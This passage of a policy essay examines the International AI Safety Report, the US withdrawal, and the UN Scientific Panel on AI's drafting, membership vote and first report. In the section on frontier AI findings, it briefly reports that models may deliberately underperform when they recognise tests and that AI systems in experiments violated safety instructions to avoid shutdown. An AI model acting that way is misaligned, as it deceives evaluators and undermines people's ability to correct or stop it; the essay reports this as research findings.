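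However, a general retreat does not explain why American officials spent time commenting on drafts. The United States also has not refused all technical cooperation. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation founded a network of government bodies, including Britain's, that work on measuring AI systems. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* describes the shared advice on testing that the network's members have published. In June 2026 a senior State Department official still saw "potential benefits" in working with partners on some issues, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). The administration seems more comfortable with technical work that it helps to direct than with an international statement about risk.

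If officials did object to the content, it is hard to guess which part. The second edition dropped the first one's treatment of bias and environmental impacts, which should have pleased the administration, since Kratsios, its representative in Delhi, complained in his speech there about "obsessions" with climate and equity. But it kept a section on loss of control, the possibility that people will be unable to stop or correct an AI system. In the same speech, Kratsios attacked policies built on "speculative risks", and he might well count loss of control as one.

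The IPCC publishes governments' comments and the authors' replies. The Safety Report's 2024 rules do not require this, so an outsider cannot compare what American officials requested with what the writers accepted. The rules also gave a dissenting panel member a milder option than leaving. The United States had used a similar option in 2008, when it entered reservations to the agricultural assessment but did not disown it.

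### The Americans who stayed

Nine of the 2026 edition's writers work at American universities, including Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The senior advisers include the economist Daron Acemoglu of MIT and the computer scientist Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The chair appoints writers and advisers directly, so none of them needed the government's permission. The report therefore lost far less expertise because of the refusal than it would have if governments had nominated its writers.

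American companies took a slightly larger part in the second edition than in the first. OpenAI reviewed the second but is not listed as a reviewer of the first. China's government still had a nominee on the panel, and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing remained senior advisers, but no Chinese company reviewed the second edition. Zhipu, which had reviewed the first, may have been too busy. Still, a government's backing appears to be a poor guide to whether its companies will help.

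Company reviewers bring knowledge that academics lack, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points to strong commercial and geopolitical incentives for developers to describe their systems' risks conservatively. Company reviewers do not write the Safety Report, but readers cannot see which sentences changed after a company commented. Reviewing the report also does not commit a company to releasing test results or acting on the findings.

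### Traces of use

Official republication of the report is easy to find, but a department can post a document without using it in a decision. The Australian Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) presents the first edition on a government website, and another page from the department presents the second, by Bengio and colleagues. Both pages name Australia's representative on the panel and the Australian organisations that contributed. These local names probably make a foreign report easier for Australian officials to accept.

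The report has also reached readers outside the countries that build frontier models. The British government published Arabic, Chinese, French and Russian translations of the first edition's executive summary. Daystar University in Kenya held an event to present the second edition, and The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* covered it at length. The article concentrated on deepfakes, cyberattacks and the loss of professional skills, which suggests that the report can interest readers in a country without a frontier AI company.

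India, which hosted the Delhi summit, supported the report. Its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote a foreword, though this was closer to praise than to a decision, and his British counterpart promised that the summit would showcase the findings. Bengio did not expect the summit to produce treaties but thought it would help countries coordinate informally. He may have been right, but this is hard to confirm because informal coordination leaves few records.

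American states can legislate without the federal government, and California has drawn on the International AI Safety Report indirectly. Its frontier AI law of 2025 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York has a similar law, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*. Before California passed its law, an expert group convened by Governor Gavin Newsom cited the first edition of the International AI Safety Report in its own report on frontier AI policy, and the law's opening findings mention that group's recommendations.

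The Californian example is limited evidence of the Safety Report's influence, because several companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily and legislators could have copied those without reading the report. Laws also influence the report. Bengio and colleagues note in the second edition that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn voluntary practices into legal requirements, so the report partly describes laws that already exist.

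### Objections and replies

Britain chose the report's chair, supplies much of the secretariat and owns the copyright, so some readers will see the report as a British project that is international only in name. Bengio responds that the British government agreed to give the scientists complete independence, and the government says that neither it nor industry influenced the content. The rules support his claim about final decisions. They are less reassuring about smaller ones, because staff of a British government institute that also tests AI models sort the comments and coordinate the edits. Nothing suggests that the staff have abused this position, but a suspicious government would have to take their word and Bengio's for it.

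Researchers at the Oxford Martin School have recommended that AI safety institutes around the world jointly produce reports like the International AI Safety Report, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). This would make the report less British, but it would also give each participating government a role in the secretariat. A change of government in one country could then disrupt the work more than the American refusal did.

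The focus on catastrophic risk has several kinds of critics. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, has dismissed fears that AI threatens human existence, though Hinton, one of the report's senior advisers, shares Bengio's concern. Kratsios argued in Delhi that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. People who worry mainly about discrimination or working conditions may object for different reasons.

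The writers can reply that much of the 2026 edition concerns harms that people already suffer, such as fraud, sexual deepfakes and cyberattacks. Arvind Narayanan served as a senior adviser to the report and Sayash Kapoor as a writer. Both are Princeton researchers who argue that AI will probably change society gradually, as earlier technologies did. The 2026 edition also does not predict a catastrophe. It describes it as plausible that progress to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically.

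The reply is less convincing about the topics the writers left out. The first edition had sections on the global divide in AI research, market concentration, privacy, copyright and the environment. The second has none of these, because the team narrowed it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explained that this would let the report complement the UN Panel, which has a broader remit. The division of labour is sensible, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* found that many researchers favoured a report focused on advanced AI. But the narrower scope gives the report less to offer governments whose main worry is being left behind. In the foreword, Vaishnaw asks for fair access to computing power and data, and neither has a section in the report.

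One objection concerns Bengio himself. The 2024 rules let him decide the report's scope, writers and wording, and he is among the best-known people warning about AI. He also runs LawZero, a research organisation he founded to develop safer AI, and co-chairs the UN Panel, as Brookings notes. In his interview with Transformer, he argued that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement on AI. He made clear that he was not speaking as chair, but an official in a government that rejects such agreements may not find the distinction convincing.

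A prominent chair also has advantages. Bengio's scientific reputation gives the report credibility with audiences that cannot check its claims, and the report comes out on time partly because one person can make the decisions. Rotating the chair, or appointing two chairs with different views of the risks, would probably reduce the suspicion without bringing back government approval.

### What the American refusal changed

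The refusal did not delay the second edition, and every other country and organisation stayed on the panel. The American academics and companies continued to write and review the report, respectively. American officials had also commented on the drafts, so the writers missed little that the government might have told them this time. In these respects, the report was less affected than the IPCC, which has had to seek new funding and find other ways to pay for American scientists' travel.

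The report lost an advocate inside the American government. Part of a panel member's job is to promote the findings at home, and nobody in Washington now has that job. Federal officials can still cite the report, but they can no longer say that the United States helped to produce it. This loss matters more than it would in most other countries because the federal government has authority over many of the companies whose models the report describes.

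The second edition offers no evidence that other governments took the American refusal as a sign that the report was unsound or politically risky. It is a weak test, though, because those governments had committed themselves before the refusal became public. Their nominations for a third edition will be more informative. For that edition, the writers could also lose the comments that American officials still sent in 2026.

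The refusal may matter most for where the report is based in future. Britain has promised to run the secretariat until the participating countries agree on an international one. A permanent international secretariat would answer the complaint that the report is a British project. As long as the United States opposes new international bodies for AI, the other countries would have to create the secretariat without the country where most leading developers are based. They may well prefer to leave the report in London.

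## The UN Scientific Panel on AI: its design, its members and the American vote against it

The United States left the Safety Report quietly but opposed the UN Panel publicly in the General Assembly. In August 2025 it let the resolution creating the Panel pass without a vote. Less than six months later it demanded a recorded vote on the 40 people chosen as members, and lost 117 to 2. The Panel therefore has very broad formal backing for an expert body, but the country where most leading AI developers are based openly opposes it.

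### The Secretary-General's advisory body

The idea for the Panel came from an earlier expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023. He gave it about a year to work out how countries should cooperate on governing AI. Its 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and its co-chairs were Carme Artigas, a Spanish government official, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. The members served in a personal capacity and answered to Guterres, so governments did not have to approve the group's membership or what it wrote.

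The Advisory Body's seven recommendations in *Governing AI for Humanity* were a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange on technical standards, a network to build skills in poorer countries, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office inside the UN Secretariat.

States accepted the panel and the dialogue almost at once, committing to both in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy. They were more cautious about the fund and only asked the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing. In June 2026 developing countries were still asking how such options could work in practice. A panel and a dialogue cost little and commit nobody to a policy, which is probably why states accepted them first.

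The Panel is larger than the Advisory Body that proposed it and has a different role. The United Nations' *FAQ* explains that the Advisory Body was a temporary group that advised the Secretary-General on policy, whereas the Panel is a standing body that the General Assembly created to assess evidence. Unlike the Advisory Body, the Panel is not free to recommend what governments should do.

### How the drafts changed

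The Compact did not settle who would choose the Panel's members or what governments could ask of them. The President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead the negotiations, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*. Their first summary of states' views, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), outlined an open nomination process under a selection committee and a fairly active Panel, which would give early warnings about new technology and start research on gaps in countries' capacity.

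The first full draft of the resolution, in March 2025, would have created two groups. The Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to run the panel's work, and the General Assembly would have elected 40 advisers to contribute to it, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, a summary by CADE, a civil society alliance that follows digital policy.

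In May the co-facilitators replaced this with a single panel of 40. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes an appointment committee of 20 people, half of whom the Secretary-General would appoint. A new "Plenary on AI", made up of member states, would elect the other half. The Plenary would also meet twice a year to discuss the Panel's work and give it input.

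This was the closest any draft came to the IPCC's model. It would have given governments a form of the link to the Panel that developing countries wanted and richer ones opposed. Oweke recalls that developing countries also wanted a larger part in nominating experts. The second revision, on 4 June, dropped both the Plenary and the appointment committee. The Secretary-General would now recommend a "closed list" of 40 names for the Assembly to appoint.

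Neither civil society groups nor developing countries liked the second revision. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by Global Partners Digital, which campaigns for human rights in digital policy, called it a clear regression and the new appointment process "more state-centric". Dropping the committee did remove an independent check on the choice of members, but "state-centric" is a slightly odd description of a draft that also abolished the states' own Plenary. The Group of 77 and China (the G77), the bloc for which Oweke negotiated, said it could not support the draft. It wanted member states to have the leading role, and arrangements that would help developing countries write their own AI policies and laws.

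The co-facilitators kept the Secretary-General's list and negotiated the conditions attached to it, several of which changed more than once in under three months.

| | Second revision, 4 June | Third revision, June | Fourth revision, July | Final resolution, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Encouraged | Required | Required | Required |
| Most members of one nationality | No limit | Two | No limit | Two |
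| Most members of one affiliation | No limit | No limit | Two | Two |
| "Due consideration" for states' nominations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Discussions with the General Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year | Up to two a year |
| Next step towards global AI governance | A chapter in the 2027 review of the Compact | A resolution before the review | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |

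Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the two ambassadors, sent out the fourth revision as the final draft under a "silence procedure", meaning it would count as agreed unless a government objected by 1 p.m. on 18 July. A government presumably did object, because the resolution the Assembly adopted in August is different. It restored the promise that the Secretary-General would consider governments' nominations, and the limit on nationality alongside the limit on affiliation. Developing countries had lost the Plenary for good, but they kept some influence over who would sit on the Panel.

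### What the resolution settles

Under UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, the panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and UN employees cannot join. The members elect two co-chairs, only one of whom may come from a developed country, and up to three vice-chairs. Membership is meant to be balanced by geography and gender, but there are no regional quotas. The only firm rule about where members come from is a limit of two per nationality.

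Each year the Panel must produce a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It presents this report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments, companies and other groups that lasts up to two days. It can also produce shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. The Panel synthesises existing research, and a plan for it to start its own research was dropped.

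The Panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. This restriction probably made the resolution easier for military powers to accept, and Russia reminded the co-chairs of it in June 2026. Global Partners Digital objected that it could exclude many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital protect its records or help an army attack a power station. The Panel can presumably assess the first use but not the second, although much of the evidence about both will come from the same tests.

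Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself. According to Oweke, UN agencies compete for mandates and a shrinking pool of donations, and sometimes give advice that suits their own interests. States were unwilling to entrust the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, so the resolution refers to a working group of many agencies. But that office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The March draft had named the same three organisations. The UN says the secretariat supports the Panel but does not direct its scientific work, and that no UN official reviews or approves the findings.

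The Assembly can revisit all these rules in 2027, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. The first members serve until February 2029, so a government that dislikes their early reports will have a chance to change the rules while those members are still in office.

### What it leaves open

The resolution contains almost nothing on how the Panel should draft its reports, choose evidence or settle disagreements. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of governments decides such matters. Oweke says governments could not agree on a fuller set of principles for the AI Panel and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". They left the co-chairs and vice-chairs to write and apply the rules, with members who mostly meet online and are mostly unfamiliar with the UN.

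This gives the experts considerable freedom, but they must also earn trust in procedures that no government has approved. When the Assembly appointed them, Britain's representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, described some of the Panel's rules to the Assembly on 19 June 2026. According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, Bengio said that the members had met in Madrid in April and discussed what would happen if one of them strongly rejected a conclusion. They decided that each member would read the whole report at the end and either sign it or have the disagreement stated in the text. No member can veto the majority's view, and Bengio said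 that nobody had refused to sign the first report.

The rule resembles the Safety Report's footnote for dissenting advisers, and it protects the Panel from the kind of deadlock that has delayed the IPCC. It probably also softens the text. Ressa told the Assembly that 40 people who must agree "build toward the center", and that states should treat the report's findings as the minimum of what worries the Panel's members.

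### Choosing 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates

Guterres opened the call for candidates on 25 September 2025 and closed it on 31 October. Individuals applied directly, in English, with a form and a CV of up to three pages. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for expertise in AI, its applications or related fields such as ethics, economics and law. Members are unpaid, and Bengio later told the Assembly that most had attended two or three meetings a week. An expert therefore needs an employer or another source of income to support this much unpaid work.

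More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 was appointed. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies carried out an "independent review" of the candidates. All three belong to the UN system and now help run the Panel's secretariat, though their review may have been independent of governments and companies.

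The Panel has 19 women and 21 men, from 33 countries by Ressa's count. No country may have more than two members, so seven countries must have two each, including the United States and China. The news agency AP names the Americans as Vipin Kumar, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired linguist from the University of Colorado. The Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, a specialist in cloud computing at the Chinese Academy of Engineering.

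Outsiders can see the criteria and the final list of members but little of the selection process. Neither Guterres's statement nor the UN's FAQ explains how the reviewers scored the candidates, who drew up a shortlist, or how much a government's nomination helped. An appointment committee like the one in the May draft might have answered some of these questions, though the choice of its own members would also have needed explaining.

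### From consensus to a recorded vote

The UN General Assembly passed the August resolution without a vote, according to its official record. This happens when no government asks for one, and a government may stay silent because it approves, does not care or expects to lose. The record therefore supports a weaker claim than *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025), which described the resolution as a historic consensus among all 193 member states.

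At the start of its meeting on 12 February 2026, the General Assembly appointed two people, one of them an American, to a UN inspection body without a vote. It could have appointed the Panel's members in the same way, but the United States requested a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

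Ukraine abstained because of Andrei Neznamov, an expert nominated by Russia, and not because of the American objections. Its representative supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about Neznamov. He said that Neznamov's close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. AP describes Neznamov as an expert in the regulation and ethics of AI. The word "closed" had been dropped from the resolution after the second revision, but the Assembly still voted on all 40 names together, so Ukraine could not reject one member without withholding its support from the other 39.

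Several supporters regretted that a vote was held, including Uruguay, which spoke for the G77. Uruguay also credited the Secretary-General with ensuring broad geographical representation (Group of 77, 2026). Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, called on the members to uphold their scientific excellence and independence, which it considered essential to the Panel's legitimacy. Britain made a similar point about trust. China asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development.

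These replies did little to rebut the United States. The speakers mostly said what they expected of the Panel. European governments wanted a scientific body that nobody could influence, while developing countries wanted one that would help them obtain technology, money and skills.

The difference remained when the co-chairs returned in June. The G77 asked whether the first report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", particularly for developing countries. Bengio answered that the Panel does not make recommendations, because doing so would quickly politicise it. India, which belongs to the G77, agreed that the Panel should avoid prescribing policy, but wanted it to give the benefits of AI as much attention as the risks. The EU asked how the Panel kept members' employers out of its deliberations. Such a majority could shrink if the Panel satisfied some supporters at the expense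 of others.

### The American arguments

Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the American mission, called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She argued that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and that AI governance was not for it "to dictate". The Panel is not allowed even to recommend policies, so it cannot literally dictate AI governance.

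The argument is more convincing about what the Panel's work may lead to. The resolution asks the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The June draft envisaged a separate resolution on the subject, but states weakened that commitment before adopting the text. A government that wants no global rules can still reasonably see the Panel's reports as material for writing them.

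Lovelace's second argument was that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies and use them to promote "controlled surveillance societies". China has two of the Panel's 40 members, the same number as the United States, and neither co-chair comes from an authoritarian state. The rule on dissent prevents any member from blocking a finding. But serving in a personal capacity protects scientists less if their government controls their university, their research budget and perhaps their permission to travel abroad. China, Russia and the United States will each have one vote when the Assembly reviews the Panel's terms, and judging by February's result, the United States would struggle to find allies.

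Lovelace also complained about the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. This is the best supported of the three objections, because so little is public about how the UN narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40. But it comes rather late, since the resolution that the United States had let through in August already gave the Secretary-General the power to recommend the list. Publishing the scoring method could have met an American concern about transparency, and Lovelace did say that her government objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which might suggest that a different selection process would have satisfied it.

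The White House ruled this out eight days later. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) rejected global governance of AI, whoever sat on the committees. He argued that AI governance has to serve the particular needs of particular people and "so it must be local", and that international efforts are either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination. He accused forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", which in his view discourages countries from using a technology that could make them richer.

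Kratsios's choice between symbolism and sacrifice leaves out the possibility that an international body simply gives advice. A health ministry can use foreign research on a drug and still decide for itself whether to license it. The Panel's defenders would say that reliable evidence helps a small country govern AI locally, especially if it has few specialists of its own. Kratsios did not argue that other states will give the Panel's advice too much weight, though that worry would fit the rest of his case.

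He also made developing countries a competing offer. The United States would help them buy American AI systems, with finance from several of its agencies and a new World Bank fund, and would send technical volunteers through a "Tech Prosperity Corps". American companies would build the infrastructure and the buyers would own it. The offer addresses some of the G77's requests in New York for affordable finance and technology transfer. A government that accepted American equipment could still read the Panel's reports, but it might hesitate to cite them against its supplier.

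The American position is less absolute than the speech suggests. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* notes that the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations in signing the Delhi Declaration at the same summit. The United States had refused to sign the equivalent statement in Paris a year earlier. Kratsios also announced an initiative on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

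### Counting votes and counting computers

The 117 governments that voted for the members make up 98 per cent of those that voted yes or no, but 61 per cent of the UN's 193 member states, because 72 governments did not vote at all. Their absence is hard to interpret. Small missions often cannot attend every meeting, and a state that falls two years behind with its contributions can lose its vote. Some governments may have stayed away to avoid offending either side.

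The G77 made its statement on behalf of 134 countries, but many of them did not vote yes. If all 27 EU members voted yes, at most 90 of the 117 yes votes came from the G77. That leaves at least 44 G77 members that did not vote yes, including Paraguay, which voted no, and Tunisia, which abstained. This does not make them opponents of the Panel, but it does show that a bloc's endorsement is a poor guide to how many of its members will vote yes.

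The vote is good evidence that the American objections persuaded almost no other governments to vote against the Panel. It also shows that 117 governments accept the Panel's members as properly appointed, which is part of legitimacy. It is much weaker evidence of the Panel's standing, because governments gave up nothing by voting yes and did not have to read the Panel's reports or respond to them.

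The Panel's first report, from July 2026, places 75 per cent of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers in the United States, so the states that voted yes can have at most 25 per cent between them. If the Panel found that the largest training runs needed closer supervision, the United States, which has already said that it rejects the Panel, would have legal authority over most of that computing power.

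The 75 per cent figure records where large machines are located, so it does not show who owns or uses them, and a list like this can easily miss machines whose owners keep them secret. Companies own most of this equipment, not the American government, and they can use the Panel's findings whatever the government thinks of them. A company may also ignore a body that its government supports. The figure shows how much the Panel loses if American regulators refuse to listen, but not whether American engineers will listen to it.

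Governments that voted yes have a different kind of leverage. Kratsios told the Delhi summit that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. Those users' governments can base conditions for selling AI services on the Panel's findings, much as the European Union once made carbon credits for large dams depend on guidelines that India and China had rejected. An American company that wanted those customers would have to deal with the findings even if its own government did not. Writing a finding into law would require far more of these governments than their February vote did.

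## The UN Panel's first report and the dispute over its independence

In February 2026, 117 governments approved the UN Panel's members with only a list of names to judge. On 1 July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gave them nearly 60 pages of preliminary findings. Much of the criticism that followed was about independence: who employs the members, who pays for their work, whose measurements they use and who decides what they study.

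### Written for a meeting in Geneva

The Panel's members first met on 3 March. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 shorter meetings online. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the Panel with Yoshua Bengio, said at the launch that the members wrote the report in "about a month and a half", according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The report's figures run only to May, which she said "already feels like a while ago".

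The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had to deliver its *Preliminary Report* in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to open in Geneva on 6 July. Governments received the report on 1 July, which left their delegations five days to read it. The report's web page offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French.

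The report shows some signs of haste. Its executive summary says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy says only that roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The Panel also reports a 1,000% surge in monthly security fixes for the Firefox browser, but the increase it cites, from 20 or 30 to 423, is at least 1,300%. Neither slip affects a conclusion, but outside reviewers might well have caught them, and the Panel describes wider consultation with external experts as a later step.

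A fixed date also protects the Panel from a dispute over timetables like the one at the IPCC. The next report is for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, so the members have about ten months to prepare it.

### What forty members agreed on

The report lists members from 37 countries, though Ressa had wrongly told the General Assembly there were 33. Only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. In a disclaimer, the members describe the report as a broad consensus and add that no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, misquote this as "no member endorses every point". The actual wording allows for members who agree with all of it.

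Ressa told journalists that everything in the report was "the minimum we all agree on", which is still hard to reconcile with letting members reject individual points. Under that rule, some points may lack full support, and readers cannot tell which. All 40 members signed rather than have a disagreement stated in the text, so those with milder doubts presumably kept quiet about them.

The Umeå researchers argue that this defeats part of the Panel's purpose, because its mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as agreement. They want it to set out competing views and use consistent language for the strength of the evidence. The Panel partly addresses this by listing seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including whether AI's productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy, and how much AI helps private groups make biological weapons.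 It also reports economic forecasts that differ by a factor of ten. Governments can see from this where the science is uncertain, but not where the Panel's 40 members disagreed.

### The findings on frontier AI

The Panel warns chiefly that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI systems can do. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further.

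Measuring these systems has become harder. A model may have memorised the answers to a public test, or it may recognise that it is being tested and perform worse on purpose. The Panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and it cites laboratory experiments in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some companies now hold back models they consider too dangerous, but each sets its own threshold, and nobody outside the company verifies it.

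Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, is the report's most detailed case. It found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed data packets. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model. The Panel treats the episode as evidence of how much developers now decide on everyone else's behalf.

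Journalists at the launch asked what governments should do. The question was topical because in June the US Commerce Department had used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, worldwide for 18 days, and access had returned only the night before. When an Al Jazeera reporter asked why the Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release, Bengio repeated what he had told the General Assembly in June, that the Panel does not make recommendations. An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had spent years describing climate science and that "it didn't work". Bengio replied that scientists can campaign elsewhere, but that facts and preferences differ and "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example.

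Tucker and colleagues think the Panel was unfair to existing rules, such as the EU's AI Act and China's binding rules on generative AI. They argue that presenting these rules as unfit for frontier models could encourage governments to act by executive discretion, as the Commerce Department did. The American suspension illustrates the danger, but it ended before the report came out, so the report cannot have encouraged it. The Panel could reply that evidence on how well governance instruments work "remains thin", which makes it hard to vouch for any of them.

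### Members who work for technology companies

Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) names two members who work for technology companies: Joëlle Barral, a senior research director at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal research scientist at Microsoft. Oweke counts four, but even four members cannot outvote the other 36. They are more likely to influence small decisions, such as which products to use as examples and how sharply to word a criticism.

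Panel members must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest, according to the United Nations. They have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", and each has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. In February a UN official said the Panel would exchange information with private research laboratories under safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to Citizen Portal, a website that summarises public meetings.

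The report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. Published declarations would let readers quickly check whether any member was connected to the companies behind two of its examples. The executive summary cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, as an example of AI's contribution to science. A box on open-source AI mentions GigaChat, a model from Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank. Ukraine's objection to Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, concerned his role at a Russian state-owned bank. Nothing shows that a member with a stake in either example suggested it. Both mentions are brief, and almost any report of this kind would mention AlphaFold.

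Tucker and colleagues describe how other scientific bodies handle declarations of interest. The European Medicines Agency has a searchable public database, the World Health Organization has disclosure before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has confidential review by a standing committee. So confidentiality is not unusual in itself. But Oweke explains that governments set the IPCC's policy on conflicts of interest, whereas the UN Panel has to write its own. The Umeå researchers favour itemised public declarations, a standing committee, and rules on when a member must step aside.

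### Whose measurements

The Panel complains that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share. Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel then relies on much the same evidence, including benchmark scores and the doubling time for software tasks, without explaining how it corrects for where that evidence comes from.

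The charge fits some of the figures better than others. The doubling time comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models but does not sell them. The scores on Humanity's Last Exam come from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. The Panel cites Anthropic's own announcement for the initiative that gave selected organisations access to Mythos, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in presenting its model as powerful and responsibly handled.

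The Panel may only assess existing research and cannot demand a company's data. If it had left out everything that developers measured themselves, it would have had little to report about the newest models. It could still have labelled each figure with the name of whoever produced it. That would have added a line or two per page and let readers decide how much to trust each figure.

### The donors

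The Panel's secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy created by eBay's founder, for financial and in-kind contributions. It says the Panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without these contributions. It does not give the amounts, the conditions or the split between financial and in-kind support. The members held their April meeting in Madrid, so some of Spain's contribution may have been hospitality.

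Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture, but they find it awkward that a body that warns about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and firms depends on three rich governments and a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth". They propose a common pool, so that nobody can connect one government's money with a particular piece of work.

A pool would need more donors than the Panel has. The UN's regular budget would be a difficult alternative because member states often pay late or not in full, as Guterres complained at the same launch. Voluntary gifts were probably the quickest source of money. The Panel has only four named donors, so losing any one of them would presumably affect it noticeably, as the loss of American money has affected the IPCC.

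On 25 September Byline Times, a British news outlet, made a more serious allegation. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, wrote that the Panel has "close ties" to donors who financed the AI companies it assessed, and the headline names OpenAI and Anthropic. The headline also says the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, but that one quoted word doesn't show whether officials admitted a conflict that affected the report or only that some members had declared interests that had to be managed. A tie to a company's funder is also weaker than a tie to the company, though it can still matter if the funder stands to gain from how governments treat the company. Outsiders could better judge the allegation if they knew the amounts and conditions of the funding and what members had declared.

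### Governments and UN staff

The Panel chooses the topics of its thematic briefs and plans some on child safety, the environment and how well governance instruments work. But it also "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States" and will take the outcomes of the Dialogue into account. This offer should please developing countries, which had wanted governments to have more input. It also gives states a way to influence the Panel's agenda without changing the text of its report.

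Three people from the United Nations University helped draft and edit the Panel's report. They answered to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. The report does not describe a similar arrangement for the nine rapporteurs who came from other parts of the UN, including UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the human rights office. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, because the UN office that coordinates it has policies of its own.

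Two passages suggest why a firewall might be useful. The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, but it calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, developers and scientists. It also writes that the Secretary-General's proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" countries to pool resources. The members may sincerely believe both things, but an official in Washington who already considers the Panel an overreach will notice that UN staff helped prepare a report that is favourable to two UN projects.

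### Bengio's other posts

Bengio also chairs the Safety Report, which the UN Panel cites at least seven times. One citation supports the "evidence dilemma", the problem that policymakers must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. Ressa called this the central tension of the Panel's report. The reference list has two separate entries for the 2026 Safety Report. A minister who reads the same warning in both reports could easily think that two groups reached it independently, when the Panel took it partly from the Safety Report.

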